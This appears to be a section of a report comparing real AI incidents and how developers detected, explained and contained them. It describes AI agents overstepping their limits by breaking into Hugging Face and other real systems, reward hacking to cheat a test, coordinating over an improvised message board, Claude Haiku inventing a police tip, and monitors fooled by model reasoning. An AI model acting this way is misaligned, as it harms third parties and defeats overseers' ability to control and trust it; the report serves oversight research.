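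xAI also published its prompts, but neither publication nor extra checks can stop the company from approving a bad instruction. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed another directive, which had encouraged politically incorrect claims.

Days later, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects could see it searching X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

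The habit plainly favoured Musk, but this does not show that anyone intended it. xAI's explanation is plausible, since the models in *Loyalty Capture* also favoured a chief executive without being told to, but it comes from the company whose owner benefited. A researcher could test the explanation by telling Grok 4 that a different company had made it. If the model then looked up that company's owner, that would support xAI's explanation. If it still looked up Musk, the more likely cause would be something in its training, though possibly only the large number of Musk's posts in the data. Changing the prompt does not establish the cause or whether anyone intended it, and the tendency presumably remained in the weights.

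### DeepSeek-R1's weaker code

The closest real case to the Alder assistant is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In an experiment, the security company CrowdStrike found that the model wrote worse code, or refused to write any, depending on the group the code was for. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records the experiment, which was public by September 2025. CrowdStrike published a fuller report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), that November.

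CrowdStrike tested whether trigger words in a prompt affect the security of the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the company ran 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words, five times each (30,250 tests), and scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, about 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable under neutral conditions, compared with 27.2 per cent when prompts described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* adds that the model refused 45 per cent of requests related to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though it had planned valid answers in its written reasoning.

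The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If CrowdStrike divided its tests evenly, each wording had 250. The formula used for the Alder assistant gives about 410 tests per group to reliably detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent. With 250 in each, a rise this large would happen by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time, so one or two of 120 wordings would probably show it even if wording made no difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the refusals, or for a pattern of repeatedly worse results on politically sensitive subjects.

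There are at least three possible explanations for the weaker code. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage groups that the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow the party line had an unintended side effect, similar to emergent misalignment. The training data might also contain worse code about these places and groups. VentureBeat treats the results as a sign of how far DeepSeek was designed to censor, which explains the refusals better than the insecure code. A government that wants to suppress a subject has an obvious reason to want refusals, but that is not evidence that it ordered insecure code.

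A useful test would be to repeat the experiment on R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer censored questions. If the security gap shrank along with the refusals, political training would be the likelier cause. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the DeepSeek finding alongside Grok's slant. In both cases the model favoured someone with power over its developer.

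There is no public record of a repair. DeepSeek could not have rolled R1 back as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because anyone can download and keep the weights. Users can only switch models or check the code.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model repository Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without the safeguards it uses for its public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

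According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions online. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in a shared software service. Most agents already had the secret string, but they had read in published material that the grader also checked how an agent obtained it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, and the extra effort did not improve their scores.

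Hugging Face also describes the aim as cheating on the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But cheating on the test does not explain what every agent did. Some neglected their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group. One agent noted that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had attacked over six days, so it would be surprising if they all had the same motive.

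OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's training records. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing their surroundings and copying hidden answers, and this became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI thinks the improvised communication grew out of training agents to work together using an approved tool. The records show what preceded the incident, but not necessarily what caused it. An experiment by Anthropic gives some independent support for a link to reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack, eight ordinary Claude models never attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version trained to be more willing to reward-hack attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

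OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' heavy use brought down the shared service on 4 July, security staff rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route. The leaders of the response did not yet understand the importance of the message board or what the agents were using it for.

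On 19 July, a further alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They connected the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when the credentials the agents had left behind matched ones stolen from that company. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July and replaced at least two of the stolen credentials, OpenAI reports, without knowing who the intruder was.

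By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. This contained the harm without repairing the model. For other models, OpenAI is adding training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, and teaches it to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure in ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is also containment, because the model's weights were the same. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it had improved its monitors with hindsight, which made this incident easier to detect than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

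### How Anthropic judged its models' motives

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth case in that set, dating from January. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

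All four cases happened in exercises where a model had to extract a piece of secret information from a fictional company's computers. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

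In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew that claim in its September assessment because the claim had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. To test the claim, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said the systems were real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

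They also edited the transcript and ran the model again from that point. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it still acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, regardless of the evidence. If it had sincerely believed that nothing was real, the evidence should have changed its behaviour more. When a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It was evidently not indifferent to real harm, but it could keep going as long as there was any doubt about whether the internet was real.

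The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. The model knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. With a record showing that the business had existed for years, it still engaged with the company's site in about 67 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent originally. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a stronger message from the user reduced it to zero.

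Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, which led the models to explain away inconvenient evidence. It found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the exercise, and nobody outside the exercise seems to have benefited. These experiments establish fairly well what would have stopped the models, but they show less about how the models came to be this way, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with a separate case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the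 testers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found milder forms of biased reasoning in a few per cent of training episodes, but these did not become more common as training went on. However, it had left some exercises out of the final training of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. A version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the behaviour, though it still has not identified a single root cause.

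Newer models nevertheless do better. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, while the rates for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 per cent. This is the best evidence of repair in any of these cases, and the repair came without a full explanation. The evidence is limited because the later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

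The company also checked whether its monitors would have detected the behaviour. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When the company removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Probes like those Goodfire built for reward hacking would at least not depend on what a model writes.

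### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. Its instructions forbade destructive submissions but not filling in forms.

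The tip went to spam. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes this case and others in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and evaded the limits of a web tool. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

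Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits a model evading a fee better than it fits Haiku inventing a witness, since nothing seems to have blocked Haiku's task. Anthropic is changing its training, and has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Turning off access prevents these tests from producing another false tip, whatever caused the first.

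### Fast containment and slow detection

| Case | How and when noticed | Cause and beneficiary | What changed | Evidence that the change held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | By users, within days | Probably a reward from user ratings; no known intended beneficiary | Rollback began after three days | The old version lacks the update; no evidence about later models |
| Grok, May 2025 | By users, the same day | Somebody edited the prompt; motive and beneficiary unknown | xAI reversed the edit and added checks | A different prompt caused trouble in July |
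| Grok 4, July 2025 | By users, within days of release | By xAI's account, the model tried to align itself with its maker; favoured Musk | New prompt | No published test |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | By CrowdStrike, about eight months after release | Disputed; possibly a side effect of political training | No known repair | None |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Early signs in May; decisive alert on 19 July | Cheating on a test, probably reinforced in training; no outside beneficiary | Test stopped, model retired, monitoring and training expanded | The fix of early July failed within days; later ones rest on OpenAI's own tests |
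| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | In a review, up to seven months later | Biased reasoning and recklessness; no single root cause or outside beneficiary | Tests stopped, live monitors added, training expanded | Severe harm in 31–33% of simulated runs, down from 82% |
| False police tip, July 2026 | In Anthropic's logs, after 72 days | Unclear; no known beneficiary | Internet access cut, training being changed | Too early to tell |

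Developers usually contained the harm within hours or days of recognising the problem, and never had to identify a beneficiary first. Containment worked best when the developer could remove the whole source of the problem, such as an update, a prompt or a test. In early July, OpenAI blocked one route but left the agents free to look for another, and the harm resumed. Containment can therefore be quick without attribution, but knowing what the model is trying to do helps when the developer wants to keep running it.

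Misbehaviour took longest to detect where no user saw it. Millions of people were reading GPT-4o's and Grok's answers, while the break-ins and the false tip were recorded in logs that nobody had examined closely. The Alder assistant's misbehaviour would be harder to detect than either, because its users would see the flawed login code but have no reason to object to it. OpenAI's delay was partly due to staff seeing some of the misbehaviour in May and June without grasping how serious it was.

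These delays probably understate the problem, since the record contains only the cases somebody eventually noticed. A secret loyalty as well hidden as the ones Lamerton and Roger planted might never appear in the record. Conspicuous failures are also overrepresented, so users seem to detect misbehaviour more reliably than they do.

Most of the accounts also come from the developers, who choose what to investigate and publish, and have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. Anthropic revised its first account of its models' motives after six weeks. Outsiders supplied some important corrections and additions. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 independently, and METR's review of the Hugging Face attack found that far more agents were involved than people had believed. Anthropic has since given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of the four break-ins.
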